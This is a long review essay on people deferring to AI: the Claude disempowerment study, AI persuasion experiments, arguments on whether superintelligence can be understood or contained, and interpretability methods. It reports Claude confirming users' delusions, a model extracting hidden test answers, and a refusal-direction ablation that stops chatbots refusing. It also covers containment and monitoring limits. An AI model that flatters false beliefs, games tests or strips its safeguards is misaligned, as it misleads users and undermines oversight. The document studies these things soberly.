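Experimenters usually choose the dilemmas their participants face. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead examined 1.5 million real conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for situational disempowerment, in which a person in a particular situation has false beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their values.

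They illustrate the three forms with someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature when they care more about nature. Or the person might run short of time, ask the AI to write their public comment, and submit it even though it doesn't reflect their position. None of this requires a permanent loss of ability, and the person could write their own comment next time.

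A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, how far a conversation could lead to one of these results. They counted a case as "actualized" only if the transcript contained signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as a user who had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message.

They also rated conditions that might make harm more likely, one of which was authority projection, a user's positioning of the AI as an authority over them. Each scale has four levels, as in these two examples:

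| Level | Reality distortion potential | Authority projection |
|---|---|---|
| None | Claude gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings | The user treats Claude as a tool or a peer |
| Mild | Claude flatters the user or lets a minor error pass | The user occasionally calls Claude the expert on some subject |
| Moderate | Claude supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The user regularly ranks Claude's judgment above their own |
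| Severe | Claude confirms delusions or supplies made-up information | The user treats Claude as a "sovereign or divine authority" |

No human read the 1.5 million conversations. A small model filtered out the irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is an easy test to pass on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" rating counts as matching a "severe" one. The study's best-known figures depend on the distinction between those two levels.

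Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and actions was rarer. The transcripts contained signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and of actions in 0.018% (roughly 270). The researchers detected no actual distortion of value judgments, though people may not notice when their own are distorted.

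The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development. The overall rate is low in large part because software development made up around 40% of all Claude use. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential, though they expect rates to differ a lot between products.

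### Gurus, masters and prophets

Few users treated Claude as a god. The researchers sorted 539 conversations with authority projection by the role the user gave the AI, and the most common was an expert, mentor or adviser, with titles such as "Sensei". Some users called it "Master" and asked its permission for routine decisions. A smaller group addressed it as "goddess" or "Lord". Some of these conversations were role-play, and in others the rating model reversed the roles when the user demanded that Claude call *them* "Master", so the number of people who sincerely regarded Claude as divine must be smaller than these figures suggest.

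Among conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential, signs of actualized disempowerment were nevertheless more common when authority projection was more severe. The association was larger for authority projection and emotional attachment than for the other two factors the researchers examined, dependency and user vulnerability.

Some of this association may come from counting the same sentences twice, because the same model rated both things from the same transcript and the definitions overlap. For example, a user who writes "you know better than me" scores on authority projection, while one who writes "I only trust your ethical guidance" scores on value judgment distortion. A crisis may also lead a person both to look for an authority and to make bad decisions. Sharma and colleagues don't claim that treating Claude as an authority causes the harm.

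The typical pattern also looks different from the one Uyar describes. Users mostly arrived with a suspicion or a hope, asked Claude to confirm it, and built further on the confirmation. Claude rarely invented false beliefs. In one group of conversations, people who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them received replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, Claude endorsed users' claims to be prophets or God, much like the cases Rolling Stone had reported. An authority that agrees with everything doesn't impose decisions, but people can end up consulting it instead of a friend who would have told them the idea was absurd.

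Some users handed over decisions more directly. They asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, and it supplied the exact words along with instructions such as how many hours to wait before replying. Others asked it to judge whether their partner was abusive or whether they should leave. A few came back and said they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

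### Users like it

Users can rate Claude's replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did interactions in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or made inauthentic value judgments, probably because these users had noticed that something was wrong.

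Companies have long used human ratings to train chatbots, so a company that trained directly on thumbs up could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score replies during training. They had it pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts that invited disempowering answers. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones. This is better than the thumbs-up ratings would lead us to expect, but it also means ordinary training of this kind wouldn't remove the behaviour.

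In the rated sample, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The increase may have come from new Claude models released at about that time, from a change in which users left ratings, or from users becoming more comfortable discussing their problems. The data are not enough to separate these explanations.

These findings all come from one company's product, and the December sample covers a single week. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the AI that rated the conversations was also Anthropic's. The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they couldn't follow a person over several months. Someone who ruined a friendship on Claude's advice and never mentioned it again wouldn't count as a case of actualized disempowerment. For this reason, the researchers think their figures for actualized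 harm are probably too low. They also can't say what the same people would have believed or done without Claude.

### Accepting wrong answers

Deferring to an AI does the most obvious damage when the AI is wrong. In early 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School described experiments in which people tried to solve puzzles that had tempting wrong answers and could consult an AI assistant. The researchers secretly controlled whether the assistant was right. Compared with people who had no assistant, participants scored about 25 percentage points higher when it was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong, which means some of them missed puzzles they could have solved alone.

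Experts are less likely to follow an AI's wrong suggestions, but they still often do. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

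An AI can change people's minds without any special authority. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for a position on a British political issue. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

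The AI still shifted people's agreement by 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale, and by 5.9 points more than the canvassers. Of the people who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence. Canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, though their firm had worked for the charity for seven years.

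The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it wrote. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Some participants may have guessed from the speed that they were talking to a machine, so the experiments can't completely rule out that awe played a part. But once the researchers accounted for how many factual claims each persuader made, they detected no further advantage from being an AI.

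Those claims didn't have to be true to persuade people, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants also barely noticed the false claims. Their sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were false. This danger is more ordinary than worship, because people were listening to what sounded like evidence and had no time to check 37 claims in a 14-minute chat.

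Most of the effect faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. After about four and a half months, there was no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Nobody knows yet what happens when people talk to the same AI every day. In these experiments, the researchers told the AI what to argue for. A person persuaded this way has lost some control over their opinion to whoever wrote the instructions, even if the AI has no aim of its own.

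### When deference is reasonable

Everyone has to defer to other people. A patient who wanted to verify every prescription personally would need a medical degree. Sharma and colleagues say that treating doctors as authorities is common and appropriate. A doctor could still disempower a patient, because the doctor controls both the prescription and much of what the patient understands about the illness. Medical training and ethics exist partly to stop doctors from abusing this position.

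In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone who isn't an expert should choose which expert to trust. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, their qualifications, whether they have an interest in the answer, and how often they have been right before. Patients can use most of these to judge a doctor. They can get a second opinion and check the doctor's licence, and they can also sue if things go badly wrong.

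Much of this evidence is weaker for a chatbot. Fluent arguments are weak evidence when false claims persuade people nearly as well as true ones. A second chatbot that agrees with the first may have been trained on much of the same text. The company that runs a chatbot earns money when users come back, so it has a reason to please them. A track record is the best evidence available, but only for the kinds of questions on which someone has checked the AI's answers. An AI's success at spotting tumours is a good reason to take its reading of a scan seriously, but not to let it decide whether someone should end their marriage.

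Patients also keep some decisions for themselves. A surgeon can tell a patient that a throat operation would greatly improve their chance of living five more years but would probably take away their voice. Whether the operation is worth it depends on what the patient values. It is sensible to defer to the surgeon about the odds, but a patient who lets the surgeon choose also gives up the decision about which outcome matters more. People can divide decisions with AI in the same way, although this gets harder if the AI also chooses how to describe the options.

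Deferring to AI is tempting even for careful people because it can reduce their mistakes. Suppose a woman answering yes-or-no factual questions is right 80% of the time on her own, her AI adviser is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 questions, the AI will be right when she is wrong about 19 times, and she will be right when the AI is wrong about 4 times. So when they disagree, the AI is right about 83% of the time (19 out of 23). Unless she has a special reason to doubt it on a particular question, she should follow it, which reduces her mistakes from about 20 in 100 to 5.

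Suppose a million people like her face the same question. If they answer independently, about 200,000 of them will be wrong, but the majority will almost certainly be right. If they all follow the same AI, they will all be wrong on one question in 20. The average number of mistakes per question falls from 200,000 to 50,000, but the chance that the majority is wrong rises from almost zero to 5%.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the decision. If the question is how to treat a mild rash, each mistake harms one person, so fewer mistakes are better. If the question is whether a bank is about to fail, or which of two candidates is lying, a million people making the same mistake can do damage that 200,000 scattered mistakes would not. Scattered mistakes are also easier to catch. Someone who is wrong while most of their neighbours are right is likely to be corrected, but when everyone has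 asked the same adviser, there may be nobody to object.

In real life, unlike in the example, people's mistakes aren't independent, because they read the same newspapers and their doctors learned from the same textbooks. AI mistakes aren't perfectly shared either, since there are several competing models and the same model can answer differently when somebody rewords the question. The danger shrinks if people use advisers that fail in different ways, and grows if most people rely on the same one.

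Deference can also reinforce itself. Suppose the woman with the 95% adviser stops practising and her accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. When she and the AI disagree, it will now be right about 93% of the time, so she has even more reason to follow it. This is close to the loop that Uyar describes, but it doesn't require awe or a belief that the machine is infallible. She would also find it harder to notice if an update made the adviser worse. Losing a skill doesn't always matter, though, and Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS.

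## Must a more intelligent mind be beyond human understanding?

Relying on an AI would be less risky if people could follow its reasoning, but several writers argue that nobody could follow the reasoning of a superintelligence. They think the gap in intelligence itself rules out understanding, no matter what tools engineers invent.

None of their arguments shows that a more intelligent mind must be incomprehensible. Some do show that people can't have perfect predictions, complete explanations or a test that works on every program, but people don't have these for much simpler things either. The more serious difficulty is that a human life may be too short to take in everything a very large or very fast mind does.

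### Predicting a stronger player

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote the best-known early version of the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He reported that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but now they expected machines more intelligent than people to arrive soon, and they couldn't say what would happen afterwards. An author can describe a character stronger than the author, but can't write down a character's brilliant plan without thinking of it first.

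Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, makes the same point with chess. Suppose a novice could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. She could then play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves herself. Since she can't play that well, she can't predict all its moves.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, they could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

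This conclusion applies only to perfect prediction. A novice might correctly guess 39 of a grandmaster's 40 moves in each game and still lose every time because she misses the fortieth. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy accepts that people could predict a superintelligence better than chance.

The proof also assumes that anyone who can predict a mind must be as intelligent as that mind. But someone who knows nothing about chess can predict a chess program's next move by running a second copy on the same position, provided the program doesn't choose at random. Engineers do something similar when they test an AI system before releasing it, though they learn only how it behaves in the situations they think to try, and not why.

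The novice can also predict that Deep Blue will win. As Yudkowsky himself points out, she can be surer of the result than of any single move. Similarly, a client may have no idea what an accountant will write on a tax form but still expect to owe less tax.

But these predictions depend on knowing what the other party is trying to do. The rules of chess define winning, and the client knows why she hired the accountant. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what a superintelligence would pursue. Even a current model may not do what its developers intended, as when GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden test answers. And although the novice correctly predicts that she will lose, knowing this doesn't help her much.

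In an email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney questioned the popular analogy that a superhuman mind would be as far beyond people as people are beyond insects. He pointed out that insects do predict people in a few ways that matter to them. A butterfly flees from large animals, which often saves it from being caught, and cockroaches do well in human kitchens. People might likewise predict some simple things about a superior mind without understanding its thoughts. This is a fair reply, but a butterfly can't anticipate a new road through its meadow, and predicting that would help it more than knowing to flee a person with a net.

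In the same debate, Vinge softened his claim. He wrote that superhuman intelligence would produce forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. This is much easier to believe than the idea of an opaque wall.

### Explanations that fit in a human head

Someone who can't predict a move may still understand it afterwards, as chess players do when they replay a famous game with a commentary. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this would sometimes fail with advanced AI. He makes two claims about "certain decisions":

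- **Unexplainability:** nobody can give an explanation of the decision that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible.
- **Incomprehensibility:** no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of the decision.

His example is a neural network that uses a hundred facts about each applicant to decide on loans. A full explanation would list all hundred facts and every number in the network, and would mean nothing to the applicant. The bank could instead name the one or two most important facts, such as a poor credit record. But the others also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

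A full explanation becomes hopeless for larger networks. Suppose a network that decides on loans has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Reading one parameter a second without stopping would take a person about 31,700 years, or roughly 400 lifetimes. Even then, they couldn't say why the network refused a particular loan.

Yampolskiy supports the claim with a result about data compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one. So no method can give every three-digit string a shorter code of its own. The same is true at any length, so some strings have no shorter version that keeps all the information. Yampolskiy treats a decision, together with the model and data behind it, as a long string, and an explanation as a shorter version of it. He concludes that some decisions have no accurate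 explanation simpler than the model itself.

The result guarantees that incompressible strings exist, but not that any decision people care about is one of them. Strings resist compression when they lack patterns, and a network is useful because it has learned patterns. If a bank's network refused exactly those applicants who had missed more than two payments, that short rule would fully describe its decisions, however many parameters it had.

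Yampolskiy also argues that because no one has ever scored 250 on an IQ test, no one could understand a concept that required an IQ of 250. But an IQ score compares a person with other people. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, which is a measure of how rare such a person would be, not of which ideas they could understand. Nobody knows how to measure the IQ that a concept requires.

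Yampolskiy also uses Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He treats decisions as mathematical statements and explanations as proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. This confuses explaining a decision with justifying it. If a program chooses its chess moves by tossing a coin, the coin toss explains each move but doesn't justify it. Yampolskiy admits that translating decisions into mathematics may not preserve their meaning.

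More generally, he asks too much of an explanation, because all science explains by leaving things out. A physicist can use the temperature and pressure of the air inside a tyre to explain why it gets harder on a hot day. Adding the position of every molecule would make her explanation more accurate but much less useful.

By Yampolskiy's standard, people don't comprehend even the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. It has 302 nerve cells, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986, but they still can't fully explain its behaviour. Yampolskiy points out that people can't give perfectly accurate explanations of their own choices either. He notes that most can't say how they recognise a face, and that in experiments, patients with surgically divided brains made up reasons for what they had just done. He takes this as evidence that the limit applies to all sufficiently complex minds.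 If so, the limit doesn't depend on the other mind being more intelligent, and people already live with it.

The comparison with physics is weak, however, because physicists know they can ignore individual molecules, whose movements average out, while nobody has a similar guarantee for neural networks. One of the 98 facts that the bank leaves out could be the applicant's postcode, which can stand in for race. A simplified explanation therefore needs testing. The bank could improve the credit record in a refused application, keep everything else the same, and see whether the network now approves the loan. Researchers have had some success with similar tests inside current models.

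In the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), the interviewer, Lucas Perry, says that parents constantly give their children simplified explanations, which does no harm if the parents mean well. Yampolskiy agrees that an AI could be a similarly wise adviser, but says that people who relied on it would have given up control. He also warns that an advanced AI could tailor a believable lie to each listener's abilities. A child can't easily tell a simplified truth from a lie, such as the story that storks bring babies, so the parents' good intentions matter more than the quality of their explanations.

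### What no program can decide

Some writers look for a limit on human understanding in the mathematics of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, illustrate the proof with a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. One author looks up his own book and does the opposite of what he reads, so the catalogue is wrong about his book either way. A program could defeat a supposedly perfect halting checker in the same way, by running the checker on itself and doing the opposite of what it predicts.

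In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost any question about what programs do. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that behaviour. The behaviour could be printing the letter X at least once, or harming people, if someone could define harm precisely enough.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper that a journal published in 2021, applied this reasoning to AI. They showed that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

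1. Suppose that a program called Harm can always tell whether a given program will harm people when it runs on given data.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation. If T finishes, HaltHarm then does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T halts on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Running Harm on HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T halts on I. Since this would work for every T and I, it would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm can't exist.

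Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a machine from acting when it would do harm and letting it act otherwise, which requires a test for harm. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that nobody can write a program that contains it.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on intelligence. A cheap laptop can also run any program, given enough memory. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine". It follows that no procedure can decide, for every possible list of instructions, whether a clerk who carries it out will hurt somebody. Employers still hire clerks, because they only need to know whether the instructions they give will cause harm.

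*On Controllability of AI*, which argues more broadly that people can't control superintelligence, acknowledges that this proof covers only "arbitrary programs". *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) also notes that an algorithm may still solve the halting problem for some inputs. A cautious checker could answer "safe", "harmful" or "don't know", and its owners could run only the programs it marked safe. They would reject some harmless programs, so this wouldn't count as containment under Alfonseca and colleagues' definition, but it might still be good enough for them.

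Alfonseca and colleagues chose an example that shows how much people can prove about particular programs. A "busy beaver" is the program, among all those of a certain size that eventually stop, that writes the most symbols before it does. No general method can identify busy beavers. When the paper appeared, the record among programs with five states (a measure of size) was held by one that ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had been able to show that about 40 others run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration of mostly amateur researchers settled the question for all of the nearly 17 trillion possible five-state programs, confirming that the record-holder was the busy beaver, and had a computer check the proof. The six-state problem is still open, and settling at least one of its programs seems to require new mathematics. So people can solve individual cases of an undecidable problem,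 but even tiny programs can take decades.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can prove that some software is safe, such as programs for scheduling trains. They think this won't work for superintelligence, because it would use a programming language that can express any program and would take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification, and seL4 is written in C, which can also express any program. The point about the world is stronger, because harm to people happens outside the computer, where the seL4 proof doesn't apply, and nobody has a mathematical definition of harm.

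Melo and colleagues suggest building AI systems to be provable from the start, instead of training a system and then trying to prove things about it. Many neural networks perform a fixed number of steps for each input, so they always halt. In principle, someone could check the output for every possible input, but an input of only 300 binary digits has about 2 × 10^90 possible values, far too many to try. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. A second program, the judge, checks each output before it leaves the system and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless one, regardless of how the network produced it.

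The filter is only as reliable as the program that judges whether an output is harmful, and Melo and colleagues accept that writing this program is the main difficulty. The guarantee can also break when an AI works as an agent, feeding its own outputs back in as new inputs until it finishes a task, because this loop may never end. They would restore the guarantee with a counter that forces the system to stop after a set number of steps. A system that always stops isn't necessarily safe, but a computer could in principle determine whether it is, though the search might take impossibly long.

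In the 2021 interview, Yampolskiy responds to the objection that engineers don't write arbitrary programs. He guesses that perhaps one in ten projects to build general AI has a safety team, so the code from the rest might as well be arbitrary. He has a point, since nobody designs a trained network line by line, and proving properties of one is much harder than it was for seL4. But a trained network is still one particular program, and Rice's theorem doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to analyse.

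Writers continue to draw strong conclusions from the same mathematics. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) claim to prove that perfect alignment is unattainable for sufficiently general AI. This claim is limited to perfect alignment, just as the earlier one was limited to predicting "precisely and consistently". *Impossibility theorems in AI*, a list of such results, includes good advice from the computer scientist Richard Lipton that when someone proves one kind of method can't solve a problem, researchers should look carefully at other kinds.

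### Are there ideas that people can't have?

A superintelligence might still use ideas that no human could grasp. The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known defence of such limits in a 1989 article on consciousness. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if it has no way of forming the concepts needed to understand it. A rat can learn its way through many mazes, but presumably not through one where the correct turns follow the prime numbers, however long it practises, because it can't form the idea of a prime number. Human brains also evolved, so McGinn saw no reason to expect them to grasp everything. He thought the link between the brain and consciousness was probably closed to people, though not necessarily to every possible mind.

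The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He describes people as "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. He draws an analogy with computers. Early calculating machines each did a few particular jobs, but a machine that can follow any program can compute whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks human thought has crossed a similar threshold and that rats' thought has not. In his view, a superintelligence could be faster and have a better memory, but it couldn't have a kind of understanding that people lack. He thinks believing in explanations forever beyond human reason is much like believing in the supernatural.

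History gives Deutsch some support. Human brains have changed little since people hunted with stone spears, and evolution can't have prepared them for quantum mechanics, but physicists understand enough of it to build lasers. But if McGinn is right, people would never notice most of the ideas they lack, just as a rat doesn't know that it lacks the idea of prime numbers. So the lack of a clear example is only weak evidence that no ideas are closed to humans.

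The comparison with computers also doesn't establish that people can understand any explanation. Given enough time, Turing's man with paper and pencil could carry out every step of any program, even a superintelligence's, without knowing what any of it meant. John Searle made this point in 1980 by imagining a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Deutsch must also show that people can always create whatever new concepts an explanation requires, and he has no proof of this comparable to Turing's proof about machines.

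Even if Deutsch is right, people would need enough time and memory to understand a more intelligent mind. Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which is better in some deeper way. He asks whether a dog's mind, sped up and run for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. Deutsch can reply that people are above the threshold and dogs are not, so every superintelligence would be only weakly superhuman.

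Weak superhumanity, in which a machine thinks like a person but much faster, could be enough to leave people behind. If a machine thought a million times faster than a human, a person would need about 2,700 years to follow one day of its thoughts. Even if people could understand those thoughts given enough time, that would be little help in deciding what to do now.

Yampolskiy and Deutsch are closer on this point than they seem. Yampolskiy writes that people would fail "in practice" to comprehend some explanations, even if they could comprehend them given infinite time. He applies the old theological maxim that the finite cannot contain the infinite to "god-like" AI, but he admits that a machine's memory would never be infinite. Christian theology holds that God is incomprehensible because he is infinite, but even a very large machine is finite, and people have ways of dealing with finite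 things that are too large for one person to grasp.

People can understand things too complex for any one of them by writing things down, using computers and dividing the work. In the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan pointed out that reportedly no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, although people built both. Each part of the aircraft has engineers who understand it, and they can explain what the other engineers need to know in a few pages. In the same way, a thousand people together might understand a machine that no single person could.

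Whether this would work for a superintelligence depends on how its parts fit together. Boeing's engineers divided the 747 into parts that people could design and test separately. Neural networks are trained to produce good results, usually without any pressure to keep their parts separate. If each part's behaviour depended on millions of others, a thousand specialists couldn't divide the network into parts to study separately. Its size would be much less of an obstacle if it did contain separate mechanisms. This is a question about how particular machines are built, so philosophy can't settle it.

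### Does physics set a limit?

Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, tries to derive a limit on human understanding from the physics of heat. Li works at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. The argument starts from Landauer's principle, by which erasing one bit of information (a single 0 or 1) releases at least a tiny amount of heat, k_B T ln 2, where T is the temperature and k_B is a physical constant. A brain can only get rid of so much heat, so it can only process so many bits in a given time. Li writes this limit as

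B ≈ (P / (k_B T ln 2)) × Δt

where P is the available power and Δt is the time. If a single step of reasoning is more complex than B, Li argues, a person can't grasp it as one meaningful thought. A superintelligence with more power would have a higher limit and could grasp steps that people would see only as an opaque process. People could check that its answers worked but would never know why.

There are good reasons to doubt this theoretical proposal. Landauer's principle, which concerns the minimum energy needed to erase information, is well established, but Li's limit on understanding is an assumption. An idea whose shortest description is long isn't necessarily incomprehensible, since people can take in a long description a little at a time.

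The numbers don't support the argument either. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and at body temperature Li's formula would allow it roughly 7 × 10^21 bits a second. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters contains only 1.6 × 10^13 bits. The heat limit would therefore let a person go through the entire network about 400 million times a second, so something else stops people from doing that. Power is also a poor measure of understanding, since a kettle uses about a hundred times as much as a brain.

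Li could reply that dividing a superintelligence's reasoning into small steps won't help if the reasoning has no simpler form. The argument would then depend on whether such reasoning exists, and physics doesn't settle that. Li opens the paper with a point that suggests some optimism, arguing that people can understand the world only because they can ignore most of its detail.

The paper's main evidence is a move in the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators. Li takes the move to show that the reasons behind a superior system's actions become "physically inaccessible" to people. But in the same passage Li reports that experts later recognised the move as decisive. Professional players studied it, worked out what it achieved, and began trying similar moves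 in their own games.

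## What can be read in today's models

Go players worked out the reasons for AlphaGo's move by studying the board. Interpretability researchers instead try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal activity. They can find some of the concepts a model uses and change its answers by altering them. But they can't yet account for most of the activity in a large model, and some of their interpretations are wrong.

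### Finding a pattern, naming it and changing it

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. The model's parameters stay the same after training, but its activations depend on the text. A computer can record all of them, but working out what they mean is hard. A network can represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list because each concept is spread over many numbers and the concepts overlap. One number by itself therefore usually reveals very little.

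Researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes across the list, such as "raise the first number by 2, lower the second by 1 and leave the third alone" in a toy network with three numbers. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction for refusal in chatbots, using a method that is now standard:

1. They recorded the activations while the chatbots read harmful requests, and again while they read harmless ones.
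2. They averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other. The difference was a direction.
3. They labelled it "refusal", because chatbots normally refuse harmful requests.
4. They removed the direction from the activations while the chatbots were running, and the chatbots mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the chatbots refused harmless ones.

Without the intervention, the researchers would have had only a correlation. A speedometer needle tracks a car's speed, but pushing the needle doesn't make the car go faster. Interventions can also mislead, because any large enough disturbance will change what a network does. Careful researchers therefore also try random directions of the same size for comparison.

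This method finds only what somebody thought to look for, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a concept chosen in advance. It is a second neural network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. It is trained to reproduce the original activation while using as few features as possible. The features are numbered but not yet named. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how a person or a language model then labels a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is most active and noting what they have in common. If they are all about missed tax deadlines, that becomes the label.

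Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find huge numbers of features with recognisable labels, but a sensible label doesn't mean that the network relies on the feature. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which features matched something meaningful in the input but had little effect on the network's computation. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple detectors trained on labelled examples were better than sparse autoencoders at spotting harmful requests. The team then put less work into sparse autoencoders.

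### Reading words before a model says them

Anthropic published a different method in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activity that makes a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later on. They started from the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the last layer would change if somebody slightly nudged each number in an earlier layer. The effect of a nudge depends on the text, so they averaged the table over a thousand texts:

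J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is the list of activations at the chosen layer and h_final is the list at the last layer. The model already contains a fixed table, W, that turns its last activations into a score for every word. Leaving out some rescaling, the method calculates

word scores = W × J × h

and the highest-scoring words are the readout. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, and they call the patterns it picks out the J-space.

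The readout often contains words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it writes only "8", but "spider" appears in the readout partway through. To find out whether the model uses this pattern, the researchers swap it for another. If the activation contains the "spider" pattern at strength 5 and the "ant" pattern at strength 1, they change these to 1 and 5 and leave everything else alone. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes what happened in swaps like these:

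| Task | Swap | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the sport it has silently chosen | Soccer to rugby | Soccer | Rugby |
| Give the web-spinning animal's number of legs | Spider to ant | 8 | 6 |
| Name the capital of France | France to China | Paris | Beijing |
| Name an author who wrote in the passage's language | Spanish to French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue a Spanish passage | Spanish to French | Spanish text | Spanish text |

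The swap from Spanish to French changed the author but not the language the model kept writing in. So the model must also use information about the language that the lens doesn't pick up.

The lens misses most of a model's activity. About 25 of its word patterns are active at a time in the middle layers, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. But the part it does pick up strongly influences what the model says. The researchers split the model's representation of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of the variation, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

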